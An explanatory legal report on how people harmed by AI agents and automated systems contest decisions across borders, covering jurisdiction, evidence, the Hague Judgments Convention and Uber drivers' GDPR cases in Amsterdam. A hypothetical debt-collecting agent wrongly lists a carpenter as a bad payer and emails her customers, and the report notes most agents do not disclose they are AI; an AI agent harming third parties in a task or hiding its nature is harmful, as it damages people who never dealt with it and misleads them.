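# Contesting decisions made by AI agents acting across several jurisdictions

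## Who is involved, and what a harmed person must get through

Contesting an AI agent's decision across borders means getting organisations in other countries to explain what their software did, review the decision and, if it was wrong, put it right. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts by itself to reach a goal someone gave it, for example by buying goods, writing to databases or sending messages. One company may build the agent in one country, another may run it from a second, and the person it harms may live in a third. The relevant law includes data-protection, consumer and product-liability law, as well as private international law, the rules courts use for disputes involving more than one country.

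Nearly all of these rules are older than AI agents. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability rules remain national while companies develop, train and operate AI systems in several countries at once, and that scholars have worked far more on preventing harm than on repairing it. Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, sees less that is new. Courts already struggled to decide where defamation on the internet took place, and in his view AI brings "new twists, but same old issues". Both can be right, because a problem that courts never solved gets worse when it arises more often.

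### The chain of parties

Definitions of an AI agent vary. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little human oversight, plan its own steps toward a broad goal, handle vague instructions and new tasks, and change things outside itself, which in practice meant it had permission to write to a computer as well as read from it. This last condition matters most to a person harmed by an agent, because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm when somebody acts on its words. Simpler automated systems, such as a program that scores loan applications by a fixed formula, fail most of these conditions, but they can also treat people wrongly.

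An agent's action involves a developer, who builds the AI model or the agent; a deployer, who puts the agent to work; a user, who gives it a particular instruction; and an affected party, who bears the effects whether or not they dealt with any of the others. One person can hold two of these roles. For example, someone who installs an agent on their own computer is both deployer and user. The developer's role can also be split between companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they surveyed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the company that sells an agent is often not the company that built its model.

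Suppose a developer in the United States builds an agent that collects unpaid bills, and a debt-collection firm in Singapore deploys it. The user is one of the firm's clients, a shop owner in Portugal, who asks the agent to collect payment on an old invoice. The agent matches the debtor's name to the wrong person, a carpenter in Uruguay. It adds her to a shared list of bad payers and emails a warning to two of her customers, who cancel their orders. She is the affected party. She has no contract with the other three and has never heard of them.

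Even in this simple example, who counts as the deployer is open to argument. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". The Singapore firm fits that wording, but its lawyers could argue that the Portuguese shop owner does too, because he gave the instruction. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act covers deployers in the EU wherever the system's developer is based.

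### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

The carpenter cannot sue the agent, because a defendant must have legal personality, meaning the capacity to own things, owe duties and appear in court. The law grants this to humans and to bodies such as companies. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, has said that AI has no legal personality in English law, but that people and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to their use of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "an AI agent can owe nothing", so the duty has to fall on someone else. A court will probably treat the agent as the deployer's instrument, particularly if the deployer kept the power to configure it, limit it and shut it down.

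Every claim therefore needs a human or corporate defendant, and sometimes there may be no suitable one. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, raises the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the commission worries about "liability gaps" in which "no natural or legal person is liable", but thinks current systems may not be advanced enough to justify the reform. Legal personality alone would be of little use to someone in the carpenter's position. She could name the agent in her claim, but she could collect nothing unless somebody had also given it money or insurance.

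### The steps of a claim

Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, divide the search for redress into starting the process, choosing an avenue, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. They do not treat the border as a separate obstacle, and it adds several. The carpenter has to:

1. learn that an agent acted;
2. identify a person or company that answers for it;
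3. find a court or authority with jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear her case;
4. establish the applicable law, and that it gives her a claim;
5. obtain evidence of what the agent did and why;
6. win a remedy, which may be a correction, money or an order to stop;
7. get the remedy enforced where the defendant has assets.

Failing any one of the seven steps ends the claim. A court will not open a case without a defendant, and a judgment brings no money if the company has no assets within reach. If she had an independent four-in-five chance at each step, she would complete all seven about one time in five (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). This figure is only an illustration, and real chances are not independent. For example, a missing activity log can prevent her from both identifying a defendant and proving the case against them. The steps also do not always come in this order. Pi and Proctor observe that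 people often gather evidence while still choosing where to complain, and that new information can lead them to choose again.

### Learning that an agent acted, and for whom

People often do not know that software made a decision about them. Pi and Proctor give the example of Pittsburgh, which began using a program to predict crime in February 2017. The public learned of it only in October 2018, through a paper by university researchers. Sometimes a person knows the outcome but cannot see that it was wrong. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used hiring software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked ordinary, and the discrimination became visible only when someone compared the cases. Both systems were simpler than AI agents.

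Agents may be harder to notice because they send emails, fill in forms and make purchases just as people do. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents do not by default tell users or third parties that they are AI. The carpenter's customers would have read the warning as a letter from a debt collector, and she might know only that she had lost two orders.

A harmed person who suspects an agent needs to find out which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of research on AI risk. Developers and researchers have proposed verifiable identities for agents and logs of their actions, but the update says these schemes are at an early stage and their effectiveness is unknown. Published information helps little. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about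 each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries, with the gaps most common in the categories on safety and on how agents deal with other systems. Even a verified identity may not be recognised abroad. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China, notes that an identity verified by Chinese institutions has no standing in the EU's system, and that there is no agreement on mutual recognition.

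### Which court, and which country's law

People without legal training tend to confuse jurisdiction with applicable law. Jurisdiction determines which court or authority may hear the case, while applicable law determines which country's rules that court will use. Those rules may be foreign, so a judge in Lisbon might have to decide under Uruguayan law whether the carpenter's listing was unlawful. In the EU, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains, different regulations cover the two. Brussels I Recast allocates cases among courts, and Rome I selects the law for contracts.

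To answer either question, a court looks for a connecting factor, a fact that ties the dispute to a country. For an AI system, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists the place where it operates, the location of its servers, the home of its developer or deployer, and the location of the people it affects. In the carpenter's case these point to the United States, Singapore, Uruguay and wherever the servers are, and a claim against the user would add Portugal. Svantesson shows how artificial this exercise can be by imagining an Italian company that keeps its model and data on servers in the United States and Singapore while staff in India and Nigeria do the work. He remarks that only a lawyer would think of naming one place where the training happened.

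Finding a court willing to take the case may be the easier part. Australia's federal court rules, which Svantesson quotes, allow a claim over a wrongful act if any of the damage occurred in Australia. In a trademark dispute that ran through courts in Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China, a judge in New South Wales accepted that an Australian company suffers its economic loss in Australia, which was enough for jurisdiction there. If Uruguay's courts take a similar view, the carpenter can start in her own country. Consumers can often sue a foreign seller in their own country, but she bought nothing and no product injured her, so she would probably have to sue as a stranger, in negligence. In the EU, Brussels I Recast applies the same jurisdiction rules to claims over defective products as to claims over other wrongful acts. Regulators need jurisdiction too, and theirs often depends on whether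 the company has an establishment in the country, meaning a lasting presence such as an office.

The law that the court then applies can decide the outcome. For harm outside a contract, Tran notes, courts may use the law of the place of the wrong or of the damage, and standards of compensation differ widely between countries. Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, describes a system trained in the United States, used by someone in India and hosted on a Chinese platform, which produces a fake video that defames a French citizen. Pathak says that at present no country's law governs the case. That seems too strong. Svantesson does record gaps in which no country's law applies, but he also describes several countries claiming the same dispute. The French citizen would very likely find a French court with some law to apply, but the defendant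 might not have to obey it. Svantesson sees "a clear discrepancy" between how readily states claim jurisdiction and how reluctantly they enforce one another's judgments.

### Evidence

In most claims the affected party has to prove what happened, but the other side holds the evidence. The Singapore firm has the agent's log, if there is one, and the American developer knows how the model behaves. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates two sources of opacity. Modern models are hard even for experts to interpret, and companies withhold data and instructions as trade secrets. A court with power over the company might solve the second problem by ordering disclosure, but an order cannot make the model easier to interpret.

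To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Pi and Proctor point out that investigating this costs more in software cases than in others, and that a harmful result may have many causes inside and outside the system. The carpenter's customers, for example, might have cancelled anyway. With two lost orders at stake, a rational lawyer could advise her to stop here, even if she would win.

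### Contesting a decision and being compensated for it

Contesting a decision means seeking an explanation, a review, and a change if the decision was wrong. Compensation is money for the loss the decision caused. The carpenter wants her name removed from the list and compensation for the value of the cancelled orders, but she may get one without the other.

A correction and compensation require different proof. For the correction, she need only show that the debt belongs to someone else. For compensation, she must normally show fault, a causal link and the size of her loss. A company's complaints desk or an ombudsman (an independent official who settles complaints outside court) can often arrange a correction within weeks or months, while damages usually require a lawsuit, although some regulators can obtain refunds. Speed matters because the entry keeps harming her until it is corrected.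 A correction in the first week might save the second order. A judgment three years later would compensate her for both orders, but if her lawyer asked only for damages, the entry could still be in place.

An agent can cancel a purchase or restore a record, but nobody can undo the email once customers have read it. The closest remedy is a second message withdrawing the first. Pi and Proctor, following the United Nations human rights office, list several forms of redress besides payment, including restitution, which restores the harmed person's earlier position, and guarantees that the wrong will not happen again. Such a guarantee may matter more to the carpenter than money, because if the agent matches debtors by name alone, it will misidentify her again with the next invoice.

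### The parts of a working appeal

The literature on redress agrees fairly well that an appeal needs a reviewer independent of the first decision, access to the record, and power to change the outcome if it is to be more than a formality. Abiri asks for "an impartial second look" that people can reach easily, with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct both the individual result and the rule that produced it.

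An independent review cannot consist of running the same model again on the same data, or of a clerk whose job is to confirm what the system produced. Company complaints desks are weak on independence because the company reviews itself and, as Pi and Proctor observe, may have little incentive to do it well. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with a chatbot belonging to the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, one of the charity's vice-presidents accused the user of lying, then deleted the comment and issued a retraction. Pi and Proctor favour an ombudsman with expertise in AI, who would be cheaper and quicker than a court.

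Access to the record means the reviewer can see what the first decision rested on. For the bill-collecting agent, that would include the user's instruction, the data the agent consulted and the steps it took. A reviewer who sees only the final entry on the list can confirm little more than that the entry exists. The affected person also needs some of this information. For decisions with serious consequences, Abiri suggests short letters explaining the reasons in plain language, citing research which found that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions when the authorities explain them clearly.

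A review is only advice if the reviewer cannot change the outcome. In 2019, customers who complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men in similar financial positions reported that "no appeal worked". The card used an automated credit system, not an AI agent. Whether or not the limits were fair, the customers said that nobody they reached could change them.

Most of these proposals are designed for people who already deal with the organisation, as customers or applicants. A stranger first needs a way to contest a decision without an account. Under the British government's 2023 principles for AI regulation, "impacted third parties" should be able to contest a harmful decision, but the government acknowledged in its February 2024 guidance to regulators that few technical standards or examples of good practice existed for doing so.

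### Enforcement and the Hague Judgments Convention

A court cannot enforce its own judgments in another country. If the carpenter wins in Uruguay and the debt-collection firm keeps its money in Singapore, she has to ask a Singapore court to recognise the judgment (accept it as valid) and then enforce it, for instance by seizing funds in a bank account. Without a treaty, the Singapore court decides under Singapore law whether to do so.

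The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an organisation of states, drafts common rules for cross-border cases. Its *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), usually called the Hague Judgments Convention, obliges the courts of each member to recognise and enforce judgments from the others. The court asked to enforce a judgment may not re-examine the merits. It may refuse only on listed grounds, including fraud, failure to notify the defendant in time and a manifest conflict with its own public policy. It may also decline to enforce any part of an award that goes beyond actual loss, such as punitive damages. According to Conflict of Laws' *Conclusion of the HCCH Judgments Convention*, the treaty covers orders to do something as well as orders to pay, so in principle an order to delete a false record could be enforced in another member state.

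For harm caused by AI agents, the exclusions matter more. Article 2 leaves out defamation, privacy and intellectual property, which are among the most likely complaints against software that writes messages and handles personal data. Article 1 leaves out administrative matters, so the treaty does not cover a data regulator's fine. Temporary orders do not count as judgments, so an emergency order to halt an agent would not qualify.

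A judgment that is not excluded must also have one of the links that Article 5 lists to the country where it was given. For example, the defendant may have lived there, had a branch there whose activities gave rise to the claim, or argued the case without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. Harm outside a contract provides a further link only if it is death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused it took place in that country, wherever the harm itself occurred. This link does not cover lost orders. Even for a physical injury, it could be hard to say where the act took place if someone ran the agent from Singapore on servers elsewhere.

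Membership is also limited. According to HCCH, the Convention binds the EU and all its member states except Denmark, along with Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. The United States, Russia, Israel, Costa Rica and North Macedonia have signed but not ratified, and signing alone does not oblige them to enforce anything. China, India, Japan and Singapore have not signed. Kosovo deposited its ratification on 30 November 2026, according to HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026), but new members wait about a year for the treaty to take effect. Albania ratified in February 2025 and the treaty took effect there in March 2026, according to HCCH (2026), so it should take effect for Kosovo around the end of 2027. The treaty applies only if it was already in effect between the two countries when the lawsuit began.

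The absence of the United States from the Convention matters a great deal, because American companies build all three model families on which most agents run. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT, used as a chatbot rather than an agent, falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not proceed. If he had won in Australia, the Convention would not have helped him, for three separate reasons: Australia has not joined it, the United States has only signed it, and it does not cover defamation.

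Lawmakers can reduce the need for enforcement abroad by requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Article 22 of the EU's AI Act requires this of foreign suppliers of high-risk AI systems. Svantesson regards the requirement as a partial substitute for cross-border enforcement, but objects that online trade could not bear the cost if every country demanded the same. A representative gives a claimant a local address, but the company may still have no money in that country.

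The treaty seems most likely to help the carpenter against the Portuguese shop owner, because Uruguay and Portugal both belong to it, but it does not cover Uruguayan judgments for defamation or breach of privacy. A judgment for lost business would fail its test for harm outside a contract, so it would qualify only if he had accepted the Uruguayan court's jurisdiction or defended the case there without objecting to it. Article 15 still lets her ask a Portuguese court to recognise the judgment under Portugal's own law. Otherwise she can sue in Portugal or Singapore, where a defendant and its assets are. She could enforce a judgment there without having it recognised in another country, but she would have to pay for a foreign lawsuit over two cancelled orders.

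## Uber drivers who challenged automated account closures in Amsterdam

Uber's drivers had an easier start than the carpenter in Uruguay. They knew which company had closed their accounts, they had a contract with it, and although it was American, it had a European head office in Amsterdam. A driver who loses an Uber account immediately loses the income from it. Since 2020, drivers in several countries have contested decisions made by Uber's software through individual lawsuits, a complaint to a data regulator, and a collective action, which is one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims.

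The software compared driving behaviour and customer ratings with preset rules and suspended or closed the accounts of drivers who failed them, so it was not an AI agent. The claimants in the newest case say the pay system relies on machine learning, but that system also has a fixed task, which is to set pay and assign trips. An AI agent that closed accounts would fall under the same law because, as the advertising news site PPC Land points out, the legal test depends on the consequence for the person, whatever the technology.

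### Article 22 and the duty to explain

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. Its Article 22 covers solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the article bans such decisions if they have legal effects for a person or affect them about as seriously. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company, the person has consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it.

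A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. If a bank's software rejects a mortgage application, for example, the applicant must be able to ask an employee to reconsider. Article 22 does not require the reviewer to be independent of the company, so it does not guarantee the impartial second look that Abiri recommends.

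People need to know the grounds for a decision to contest it. Article 15 entitles them to know that an automated decision exists, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to know what consequences to expect. Scholars disagreed for years over how much this required. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time") that Sandra Wachter and two colleagues read it narrowly, as a right to general information about how a system works, which a company could supply before deciding anything. Others replied that the right to contest a decision would be worthless without the reasons for that particular decision.

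Both articles depend on the word "solely". Under the European regulators' guidelines, an employee who merely approves the software's output does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. If the review is real, Article 22 does not apply, even if the software did most of the work.

### Why drivers from Britain and Portugal could sue in Amsterdam

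Uber B.V., which runs the platform in Europe, is based in Amsterdam. Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue a company either in an EU country where it has an establishment or in the EU country where they live, so a driver living in Lisbon could choose between the Netherlands and Portugal. The British drivers filed their case in October 2020, when the GDPR still applied in Britain during its transition out of the EU. Their claim did not depend on that, because the regulation also covers any use of personal data in the context of a company's EU establishment, wherever the people concerned live.

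Suing Uber in its home city also avoided the carpenter's last obstacle, because an Amsterdam judgment against an Amsterdam company needs no recognition in another country. But the drivers had to litigate in a foreign language under foreign procedure, which few of them could have paid for alone. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, brought three British drivers' claims, and an international alliance of transport workers represented a fourth driver from Lisbon, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

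### The lawsuits, 2020 to 2023

The drivers lost at first. In March 2021 the District Court of Amsterdam held that Uber had not made solely automated decisions about them, and it therefore refused them an explanation as well. Uber told the court that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end the contract. The drivers could hardly have known what happened inside that team, but they did not contest Uber's description. Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, so the court accepted it.

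The court ruled more favourably for drivers at Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. Ola's software deducted money from drivers' pay when it classified a ride as invalid. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria for these decisions and the role each played, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had recognised such a right before.

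A month later, on 14 April 2021, the District Court gave other drivers everything they asked for. The UK Human Rights Blog reports that the court annulled Uber's decisions to dismiss them over alleged fraud, gave the company one week to reactivate their accounts, and awarded €3,536.89 in costs. This was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not take part, so the judge never heard Uber's account of its risk team. It is the only ruling in this group of cases that ordered Uber to give drivers their accounts back.

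The four drivers who had lost in March appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided their case on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, discusses each driver's case in turn. Uber had told all four that the closures were final, but only the message to the third driver described the alleged misconduct. The company's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules. Uber said that two employees then examined each case under internal protocols and considered facts beyond the software's output.

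This time the court asked what the employees had contributed. Uber did not explain this, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted the first, second and fourth drivers or heard their side. It considered the reviews little more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. Uber had therefore breached Article 22 in those three cases. It had interviewed the third driver before closing the account, and the court accepted the interview as real human involvement. Because there was no breach in that case, the third driver had no right to an explanation.

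Uber also argued that the details of its fraud checks were trade secrets, which dishonest drivers and competitors could exploit. The Court of Appeal ruled that refusing to disclose anything on this ground was neither necessary nor proportionate. According to Metikoš, the court thought that partial information would protect the companies' secrets well enough. Uber had to explain the factors in the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", fully enough for drivers to understand why they had lost their accounts, but it did not have to publish its code or the exact thresholds.

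Metikoš considers the judgments a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. He finds the court's reading of the English and French texts of Article 15 unconvincing, and notes that in 2020 the Austrian regulator ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. His objection matters most when a person approves a decision that an algorithm largely shaped. The AI Act, still a draft when he wrote, later added a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

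The EU's Court of Justice has since closed part of this gap. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring company, it held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), it required companies to explain to the person affected the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

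The Court of Appeal had ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the drivers, with a penalty for each day of delay. On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not done so for two of them, one British and one Portuguese. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that the company had described only the human review that the higher court had already dismissed, and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The penalty was €4,000 a day for 146 days. The judge refused to cap it, and wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. The court found Uber's explanation to another driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

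Dutch courts award penalties like this €584,000 to the claimants, although newspapers called it a fine. If the two drivers shared it equally, each would receive €292,000. Three years after the case began, they still lacked the explanation, and the order had not restored their accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, records the penalty but does not mention any payment.

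### The French complaint and the lead authority

Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019. He suspected that the app treated drivers differently and asked Uber for its data on him, but he says the company refused or answered only in part. After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him without an explanation. According to Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*, he believed that an algorithm had disconnected him and took his suspicion to CNIL, the French data regulator. He also got help from PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that assists platform workers in obtaining their data.

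The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, brought the main complaint to CNIL in two filings, which the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody dates to June 2020 and September 2021. The firm puts the number of drivers at 172, PPC Land at 171, and CNIL at "more than 170".

CNIL could not decide the case itself. When a company operates across the EU, the GDPR puts one national regulator, called the lead authority, in charge of the investigation. This is normally the regulator in the country where the company has its main establishment, which for Uber is the Netherlands. People can complain to the regulator in their own country, in their own language, and that regulator passes the case on and remains involved. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who may object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all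 the regulators sit, settles the dispute.

The Dutch authority opened its investigation in April 2021. It eventually split the complaint into three decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) sets out the grounds of all three and the dates of the first two, while Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, dates the third:

| Decision | Time since first complaint | Fine | What Uber did wrong |
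|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | 3 years 6 months | €10 million | Failed to inform drivers properly about their data |
| 22 July 2024 | 4 years 1 month | €290 million | Sent drivers' data outside the EU unlawfully |
| 17 August 2026 | 6 years 2 months | €824.99 million | Let software suspend or close accounts without human involvement |

The smallest fine concerned the problems closest to those Ben Ali had described. Corder (2024) reports for the Associated Press that Uber had not disclosed how long it kept drivers' data or named the non-EU countries that received it. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), also found that drivers needed too many steps in the app to reach the form for requesting data, and that the labels along the way did not lead them to it. Uber objected that no law fixes how many steps a request may involve.

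The authority based the largest fine on two kinds of automated decision. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they suspected of fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare. They also suspended the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, and sometimes closed them permanently. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the legal basis as Article 22 and Article 13, which requires companies to inform people when they collect data. The finding on fraud covers suspensions made without any human involvement. It is narrower than the Court of Appeal's finding, which concerned permanent closures after a human review that the judges did not consider meaningful.

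Reports differ on which years the decision covers. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* give 2020 to 2022. The period 2018 to 2022 is better supported, as it appears in the report by Sterling, for which Reuters reviewed the decision, and in PPC Land's summary of the authority's statement. Neither side had published the full text of the decision when the fine became public.

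The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The law caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's 2025 turnover was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion, and the fine was a little under half of that.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine exceeds €6 million for each of those drivers, but the figure of 126 covers a single year and excludes temporary suspensions. The authority has published no total. The parties also dispute whether Uber automated permanent closures. Sterling reports that Uber says it never did, while DutchNews.nl reports that the company says it *no longer* closes accounts permanently by automated systems alone, which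 suggests that it once did. An appeal would have to settle this, and PPC Land reports that Uber has filed one. The company is also still contesting the two earlier fines. Courts often reduce or annul large GDPR fines.

### What a fine does for a driver

Fines go to the Dutch state, not to the people who complained. After the €290 million decision, ADCU's *Fair Pay for All* told members that "drivers received nothing". The regulator has imposed about €1.125 billion in fines in response to the French complaint. But the two drivers who went to court won a right to €584,000 between them.

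Drivers still working for Uber may have benefited, because the Dutch authority says that Uber has stopped the practices it penalised. This comes too late for someone who lost an account in 2019 and found other work. A driver can use the authority's findings as evidence in a claim for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, but still has to prove a loss and its cause. A suspension of a few days could mean a loss of a few hundred euros, which would not cover a lawyer's fees.

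*GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2026), a survey by the law firm CMS, concludes that fines have so far mattered more than damages there, possibly because courts award small amounts. It also concludes that pending mass claims could change this. PersonalData.IO told Reuters in August 2026 that it was preparing a mass claim for drivers.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for multinational companies. Its Dutch contact point, which cannot fine companies, also examined a complaint about Uber's treatment of drivers. It offered to mediate, but the two sides could not agree on the terms. According to the OECD, the contact point found in its final statement of May 2025 that Uber's account closures lacked transparency and an effective complaint procedure. The guidelines do not bind companies, so the statement did not change any driver's account.

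### The collective action over pay

In September 2026 the non-profit foundation Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in the Amsterdam District Court over how the company's software sets drivers' pay. The foundation had sent Uber a formal demand in November 2025. ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), a European trade union invitation, described the demand as the first collective legal step of its kind for Uber drivers in Britain and Europe. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) puts the number of drivers at about 241,000.

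The group, according to the official extract of the summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, consists of everyone who has driven at least one trip through the app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The defendants are Uber B.V. and its American parent, which the foundation treats as jointly responsible for the data. It makes three claims:

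- Uber breaches Article 22 because software alone decides what a driver earns from a trip and which driver gets it.
- Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, and did not inform drivers properly about it.
- Uber sent their data to the United States without adequate safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023, a period that overlaps with the subject of the €290 million fine.

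The foundation asks the court to stop the automated decisions and the training, to order Uber to destroy the data it used for them, and to award compensation. It also wants Uber to hand over the profit it made from the data. Uber denies the claims.

The main question under Article 22 will be whether paying a driver slightly less for a trip affects them seriously enough for the article to apply. In 2021 the District Court held that the drivers had not shown a serious enough effect from the system that matches them with passengers. But on appeal in 2023, London drivers won access to most of the information they wanted about matching, pricing and fraud scores. The Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation to Article 22 decisions, so the drivers' win implies that it considered at least some of these decisions significant. One lower fare may have a trivial effect, but the same system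 sets every fare, so the effects could add up.

The foundation hired Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate the loss. In Oxera's preliminary report, 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour on balance, and their incomes fell by an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% of the drivers lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that real hourly pay fell by £3.44 for the affected British drivers and by €7.15 for the affected Dutch drivers.

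These averages apply only to drivers who lost income. About half of the Dutch drivers and a third of the British ones lost none, so multiplying the average by 241,000 would greatly overstate the damage. The data came from drivers' own access requests, and drivers unhappy with their pay may have been more likely to make one. Uber can also argue that pay fell for other reasons, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. Still, the foundation had trip data for a first estimate only because drivers used the right of access, the same right that Ben Ali struggled to use.

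Since January 2020, Dutch law has allowed foundations and associations to claim damages for a whole group. Before that, they could seek only an order or a declaration. The organisation must be non-profit and well governed, have enough money to run the case, and represent enough of the people concerned. The case must also have a sufficiently close link with the Netherlands. A Dutch defendant alone is not enough, but a foundation suing Uber can also point out that Uber B.V. runs the platform in Europe from Amsterdam. The court decides whether these conditions are met before it considers the merits.

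People who live in the Netherlands are part of the group unless they opt out, while people abroad normally have to opt in. The figure of 241,000 is therefore the number who could benefit, and a driver in Warsaw or Lyon who never hears of the case may get nothing. Article 80 of the GDPR lets an organisation seek compensation for people who have instructed it. It also lets countries authorise claims without instructions, but does not mention compensation in that case. Whether a foundation can obtain damages for drivers who never signed up remains in dispute.

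Drivers pay nothing to join. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* names an outside funder, Innsworth Capital, which bears the cost if the case fails. If it succeeds, the foundation will ask Uber to pay the funder's costs and fee. If Uber does not pay them, they come out of the compensation, with the fee limited to 25%, or 22.5% for union members. A driver awarded €7,500 could lose up to €1,875 to the fee, plus a share of the costs. This funding allows claims by people who could never have sued alone, but it also gives the funder a stake in when the case settles and for how much.

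### Changes to Article 22 and to GDPR procedure

The EU may soon loosen Article 22, the rule the drivers rely on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, which was still a proposal in August 2026. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. A company could use software alone even where a human could have made the decision.

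According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that proposal. This seems right for the ban itself, since Uber could have argued more easily that its contracts with drivers required instant fraud checks. But the proposal keeps the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, so a driver whom software removed without warning or review could still have complained.

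EU law is moving in the opposite direction for platform workers. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also entitles workers to an explanation of decisions that software merely supported, the case Metikoš worried about.

To reduce delays, a new EU regulation on GDPR procedure will normally give lead authorities 15 months to complete a cross-border investigation from April 2027, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The Dutch authority took 64 months from opening its Uber investigation to the last fine, more than twice the new maximum. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints regulators must accept and when complainants may comment, but it does not give complainants a share of the fine.

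The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR, with the change taking effect in February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by software alone on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform people about the decision, let them comment, and provide human intervention and a way to contest it. If Uber automatically closed a Manchester driver's account, the driver would have to show under British law that Uber failed to provide these safeguards, because automation alone is no longer presumptively unlawful. In Amsterdam, the same driver can still invoke the EU's Article 22 against Uber B.V. if the court accepts the foundation's argument that the company's Dutch establishment brings its use of drivers' data under the EU regulation.

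## AI agents that harmed outsiders during testing

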